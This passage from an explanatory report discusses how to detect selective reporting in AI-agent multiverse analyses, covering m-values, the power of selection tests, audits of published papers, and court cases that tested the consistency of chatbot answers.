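An estimate that rests on five specifications is rough. If p is the share in the tail, the standard error of the m-value is 2 × √(p(1 − p)/K), or 0.022 here, and the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.02 to 0.11. This range assumes that the 200 specifications are independent. Miao and colleagues calculate the uncertainty by resampling whole runs instead, because each of their agents fitted a hundred specifications while looking at its earlier results, so 200 specifications could come from only two runs. A ministry that takes one result from each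 of forty runs cannot measure small m-values, because the smallest nonzero value it can get is 0.05.

Miao and colleagues prove that the m-value is calibrated, meaning that a report drawn at random from the reference distribution is equally likely to have an m-value anywhere between 0 and 1. A test that flags values below 0.05 would therefore raise a false alarm on 5% of such reports. That rate may not hold for real reports, because an honest analyst does not choose a specification at random. Miao and colleagues also include every acceptable specification that the agents tried in the reference distribution, whereas a report usually leads with one its author preferred. The ministry can make a fairer comparison by using only the main result of each complete run, though 200 results would then require 200 runs.

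### Human research on immigration

Miao and colleagues applied the method to the human analyses of whether immigration affects support for the welfare state. Their own agents, with opposing and neutral personas, produced the reference distribution for about $100. It contained the 4,392 specifications that had passed review. The middle 95% of the Z-statistics ranged from −5.3 to 2.9, so analyses of one dataset could pass review and find anything from a strongly significant negative effect to a significant positive one. The middle 95% of the effect sizes spanned a range 2.8 times as wide as the average analysis's own 95% confidence interval.

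They then located 897 results from 42 human teams in this distribution. Random draws would have put 5% of them below an m-value of 0.05 and 1% below 0.01. The actual figures were 13.5% and 1.8%. Among the statistically significant human results, 40% had an m-value below 0.05, compared with 16.7% of the agents' significant results. (The agents' figure is above 5% because significant results tend to lie away from the middle.)

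Miao and colleagues consider this consistent with substantial selective reporting. Every result outside the range from −5.3 to 2.9 is significant, so the percentages imply that about 34% of the human results and 30% of the agents' were significant. The human teams reached significance only slightly more often, but their significant results were more extreme. Standard errors that are too small would also produce this pattern. An AI reviewer had corrected faulty standard errors in the agents' analyses, but the comparison used the human results as the teams had reported them.

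The m-values did not depend much on which AI system built the reference distribution. When Miao and colleagues rebuilt it with Codex, the human results kept nearly the same order (a rank correlation of 0.93), and the two versions agreed on whether a result's m-value was below 0.05 in 93% of cases. But they disagreed on about 63 results, which is a lot compared with the roughly 121 that were below 0.05 in the original version. A ministry should therefore not rely heavily on an m-value close to the threshold.

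### How much selection the test detects

Suppose the vendor draws n runs from the same distribution as the ministry and sends the most favourable one. The two-sided test flags a favourable report if it lies in the top 2.5% of the distribution. All n runs fall below that cutoff with probability 0.975^n, so the test flags the best of n with probability 1 − 0.975^n. This probability is only 22% for the best of ten, and the vendor would have to choose from about 27 runs for it to reach 50%.

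The ministry can do better by deciding in advance to look only for reports that are too favourable. This one-sided test flags any report whose result would fall in the most favourable 5% of fresh runs.

| Runs the vendor chose from | Two-sided test flags the report | One-sided test flags the report |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 5% | 10% |
| 5 | 12% | 23% |
| 10 | 22% | 40% |
| 20 | 40% | 64% |
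| 40 | 64% | 87% |
| 100 | 92% | 99% |

Both tests usually miss mild selection. Suppose the ministry initially thinks a report is equally likely to be a single run or the best of ten. If the report passes the two-sided test, the probability of selection falls only from 50% to 45%. Yet in the earlier example, choosing the best of ten was enough to reduce the likelihood ratio of a favourable report from 3.5 to 1.12.

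A vendor that expects the test can also build its own reference distribution and send the most favourable report that would pass. If the runs' estimates are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2 points, the one-sided test passes reports up to 3.3 points above the average. The best of forty runs would exceed the average by 4.3 points, so the test reduces the exaggeration by only about 1 point. The ministry could lower the limit to 1.7 points by flagging the top 20% instead. It would then flag one in five of the vendors that made only a single run, which is acceptable if a flag leads only to a request for an explanation.

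The test is better at detecting leading instructions, which a commitment to one run does not prevent. Suppose the vendor rehearsed until it found a prompt whose runs are, on average, one standard deviation more favourable than the ministry's. The one-sided test would flag 26% of single runs with that prompt, and 95% of reports chosen as the most favourable of ten such runs. The ministry can use the test without knowing which phrase in the prompt caused the shift.

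When the runs split between two common options, however, the m-value may fail to reveal selection. On trading volume, where 90 of Gao and Xiao's 150 agents counted dollars and 60 counted shares, a report with the middle dollar figure would have an m-value of about 0.6, and one with the middle share figure about 0.4. Someone could choose between dollars and shares purely for the conclusion without the m-value showing it, because it measures only how unusual a result is, and neither result would be unusual.

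### Fixing the alternatives before estimating them

Running more agents mostly produces more copies of the popular analyses, so Gao and Xiao tried listing the alternatives directly when they assessed ten published papers from a management journal. One agent reproduces the paper's main estimate. Another lists the forks and their options, which numbered between 138 and 266 per paper. A third rates each option as valid, questionable or invalid, picks four to eight important forks to combine into a grid, and decides how to calculate the p-values. Another agent estimates every specification in the grid only after these choices are made, and a reviewer then checks the code.

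The agent has to judge validity before it sees the estimates, because otherwise it could declare the inconvenient ones invalid. The reader would then be comparing the report with a selected set of alternatives, which is no better than a selected report. Settling the p-value method in advance prevents a similar problem, since changing that method alone can make a result significant.

The ten assessments produced 1,755 specification estimates and cost between $28 and $96 per paper. Gao and Xiao counted a specification as supporting the published conclusion if its estimate had the same sign as the published estimate and was significant at the 5% level. The table shows five of the papers, which they kept anonymous.

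| Paper | Specifications with the published sign | Specifications supporting the conclusion | What the assessment found |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 30% | The effect is probably about half the published size |
| C | 95% | 3% | The published standard errors ignored that whole areas received the treatment together |
| E | 22% | 0% | The result came from comparisons with units that had already received the treatment |
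| F (main result) | 100% | 67% | The result held in every specification using the form the authors had argued for |
| J | 93% | 47% | Nearly all the supporting specifications also found an effect before the treatment |

A single analytical choice often made a large difference. In Paper A, 58% of specifications that used the published definition of the outcome supported the conclusion, compared with 2% of those that used the alternative. The papers' statements about their own robustness were unreliable. Five of the ten papers gave an assurance about an analytical choice that their own data or output did not support. The ten papers were not a random sample, so these proportions may not apply to the journal as a whole.

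*An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research* (Gao and Xiao, 2026) extended the approach to 324 papers that rely on 13 natural experiments. These are events that affected some firms and not others, such as a trial of new trading rules. The agents that rebuilt a paper's data could not test the event's effect on any outcome, and none of the agents could read published critiques of the paper. An auditor fixed the grid of specifications and the p-value method before anyone estimated an alternative. The grids contained 62,409 specifications in total.

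On average, 25% of a paper's specifications supported its claim, meaning that they had the published sign and a p-value below 0.10. The median was 15%, and 23% of the claims had no supporting specifications. An average of 68% of specifications had the published sign, regardless of p-value. If there were no effect, about 5% of specifications would support a claim by chance, and the average was 7% for the 16 papers that had reported finding no effect.

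These figures probably make the literature look weaker than it is. The agents reproduced only 42% of the papers' main estimates, usually after rebuilding the data from newer versions of the original databases. Average support was 41% for the claims they could reproduce and 14% for the rest. When the agents found the authors' data or code, they reproduced 15 of 18 estimates. The ministry has the vendor's files, so it should have less trouble reproducing estimates.

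Among the reproduced claims, support fell as the specifications moved away from the published one. The paper's own specification supported the claim in 81% of cases under the auditor's p-value method. Support averaged 64% with one choice changed and 47% with three or more changed. This pattern would appear if authors picked favourable specifications, but also if they picked good ones and the alternatives added noise. Gao and Xiao stress that a study can be credible even if its claim doesn't hold in every defensible specification.

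### Choosing what to compare with

The ministry's own choices can also slant the reference distribution. Rohrer and colleagues warn that every researcher may end up with their own multiverse. They describe a 2019 study by Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski, who ran a large set of specifications on three datasets and concluded that any association between digital technology and teenagers' well-being is small. Jean Twenge and co-authors disputed some of those choices, ran their own set on the same data, and found a substantial negative association between social media use and girls' well-being. Jessica Hullman, in the blog post *What a multiverse good for anyway?*, sees no reason to expect experts to agree on a set of analyses more easily than on a single one.

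Gao and Xiao's assessments of ten papers show how much the choice of model can matter. They repeated the whole procedure with a model from another company, and its overall verdict matched the first model's for six of the papers. For Paper H, the first model tested significance by redrawing the study's random assignment, and no specification supported the conclusion. The second model used a different standard method, and 38% of its specifications did. For Paper I, support rose from 10% to 46% because none of the second model's specifications adjusted for a trend that predated the treatment.

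In the finance study, the auditor's choices made less difference on average. When another agent restored the authors' options wherever the auditor had excluded them, average support across the 251 claims rose from 23% to 26%. This is some reassurance that the auditor was not simply excluding whatever the authors had done, but the effect on any one claim could be very different from the average.

The ministry can reduce the problem by combining proposals from several models, as Gao and Xiao recommend. It should also publish its prompts, models and rules for accepting an analysis before it receives the vendor's report, and let the vendor object to them. Otherwise the ministry could build several reference distributions and keep the one that makes the report look most extreme. Miao and colleagues say that an m-value is meaningful only relative to a declared set of analyses and a declared way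 of generating them.

Some of the variation in a reference distribution may come from analyses that answer different questions. Rohrer and colleagues cite a reanalysis of the red-card study in which Katrin Auspurg and Josef Brüderl found much less disagreement when they included only analyses that plausibly aimed at the same quantity. If the ministry wants to know about refusals that a tribunal overturned, runs that count internal reviews do not belong in the comparison. In the finance study, the auditor marked options that changed what an estimate measured, and Gao and Xiao excluded specifications with those options when they calculated support. The ministry could do the same, provided it chooses its question before it sees any results.

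### When the unusual analysis is the better one

A vendor with an extreme m-value may reply that its analysis is unusual because it is better than the rest, and this can be true. In Paper J, 91 of 192 specifications supported the published conclusion, but 90 of those 91 also found an effect before the treatment, when there could not have been one. The comparison that did well on this check followed the same units over time. It found an effect close to zero, and only one of its 96 specifications supported the conclusion. A specialist who reported only that analysis would have disagreed with a large share of the grid, and would probably have been right.

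The ministry should therefore treat a low m-value as a reason to ask the vendor why it chose its analysis. It should ask for an answer it can test, because an AI analyst can write a plausible explanation for almost any specification. For instance, the ministry could apply the vendor's method to the months before the benefits system was introduced. If the method shows an improvement in those months too, the vendor's argument for the method is much weaker.

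In *Stop Treating Metascientific Heuristics as Quality Filters in AI Review*, Hullman (2026) objects to using robustness to decide which research deserves attention. If journals favoured results that hold across most specifications, researchers would have less reason to pursue methods that work very well under some conditions and badly under others, as early language models did. Hullman also doubts that leaving the final decision to human reviewers would solve this, because people with little time tend to rely on whatever a system flags. These concerns apply most strongly to journals that screen thousands of papers. The ministry has only one evaluation, so it has time to investigate a flag, though an official in a hurry could still mistake a low m-value for proof of manipulation.

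### Agreement on the wrong answer

Fresh runs can agree closely and all be wrong, because AI analysts choose from a narrower range of methods than human teams do. About a fifth of the human results on immigration, for example, came from types of statistical model that Miao and colleagues' agents never fitted. A human analyst who uses such a model may get an extreme m-value without having picked the result from several analyses. A vendor will look typical if its AI analyst overlooks the same methods as the ministry's. Adding AI models from other companies helps only if they don't overlook those methods too, so the ministry should also ask a specialist which reasonable options are missing.

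Repeated runs also share any mistake in the question, as happened in *Matter of Weber*, a 2024 New York decision about a family trust that had kept a property in the Bahamas. An expert witness had estimated what the trust lost by not selling the property and had used Microsoft's Copilot to check the calculations, but could not remember the prompt. The judge asked Copilot what $250,000 invested in a particular fund at the end of 2004 would have been worth in January 2021. On three court computers, Copilot gave answers of $949,070.97, $948,209.63 and slightly more than $951,000.

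The judge thought that any variation called Copilot's reliability into question. That is reasonable for a calculation with one correct answer, although the three figures differ by only about 0.3%. But the expert's assumptions were a much bigger problem. The trust did not own the property until 2008, the expert had ignored its actual sale for $485,000 in 2022, and nobody had shown that the trustee would have chosen that fund. Repeating the query would not have revealed any of these problems, because the prompt already contained the amount, the dates and the fund.

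The judge had rejected the expert's estimate on those other grounds before turning to Copilot. The judge also wrote that lawyers must disclose when AI has generated evidence, and that such evidence should be subject to a hearing on whether experts in the field generally accept the method. The decision does not require lawyers to disclose how many times they ran the AI.

### Why a share of runs is not a probability

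If 70% of the ministry's runs find an improvement, that does not mean the system has a 70% chance of working. Rohrer and colleagues discuss this mistaken inference under the name "illusion of probability". Hullman explains that the analyses in a multiverse are not random samples from a well-defined population. Some may be much more likely to be right than others, and many share the same flaws.

The share of favourable specifications also depends on how finely someone divides the options. Suppose there is one way to count appeals, which shows an improvement, and one way to count internal reviews, which does not. Half of the specifications are favourable. If an agent replaces the single count of appeals with three counts that use different time limits, and all three show an improvement, the share rises to 75% although nobody has learned anything new about the system. Adding more specifications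 does not fix this. Hullman cites a calculation by Fishman and Sekeres that, when AI makes analyses easy to run, each paper would need about 7,000 specifications, up from roughly 50 today, to keep the rate of false discoveries constant. No reader could judge whether each one belonged in the set.

For some questions, how often an answer comes up is more informative. In *United States v. Deleon*, a federal appeals court had to decide whether a robber who pointed a gun at a cashier had "physically restrained" the cashier, which would increase his sentence. Judge Newsom's concurring opinion (2024) describes asking Claude the same question twice and being unsettled by slightly different answers. Newsom then asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini for the ordinary meaning of the phrase ten times each, in a new chat each time. The wording varied, but the answers consistently involved bodily contact or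 some physical device or barrier. Newsom took this "common core" as a reason for more confidence, and wrote that wildly different answers would have reduced it.

Newsom was asking how people use a phrase, and wrote that the ideal evidence would be a survey of every living speaker of American English. Variation among the answers could therefore reflect real variation in usage. Whether wrongful refusals fell, by contrast, has one correct answer, regardless of how many runs agree on it. Even on the legal question, thirty answers to one wording do not show how the models would have responded if asked directly whether pointing a gun fits the phrase. The answers also did not decide the case, because earlier rulings bound the court to uphold the longer sentence. But Newsom printed all thirty in an appendix, so readers can check whether they have a common core.

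### What a presenter should report

A presenter who wants to be fair could summarise many runs, but any single summary can mislead. The median hides a split among the runs, such as the one between dollars and shares. The full range shows that the runs disagree, but one faulty run can set either end. The range also tends to widen with more runs. The share of runs that reach each conclusion shows a split clearly but leaves out the size of the effect.

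The vendor should therefore report the share of its runs that reached each conclusion, the median, and a range that leaves out the most extreme runs, and should break these down by the fork that matters most. For example, it could report that 24 of its 40 runs found a fall in wrongful refusals, 13 found no clear change and 3 found a rise, and that a fall appeared in 20 of the 22 runs that counted appeals but only 4 of the 18 that counted internal reviews. The ministry would then know that it needs to decide which measure it cares about, which it could not have learned from the vendor's favourite report or from an m-value. The vendor can still recommend one analysis and explain why.

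The ministry can check such a summary with fresh runs, though these would not show how many runs the vendor made. If the vendor says that 60% of runs with a given prompt and model are favourable, the ministry can make forty runs for about $140. If the true rate were 30%, it would expect about twelve favourable runs, and the chance of seeing twenty or more would be below 1%.
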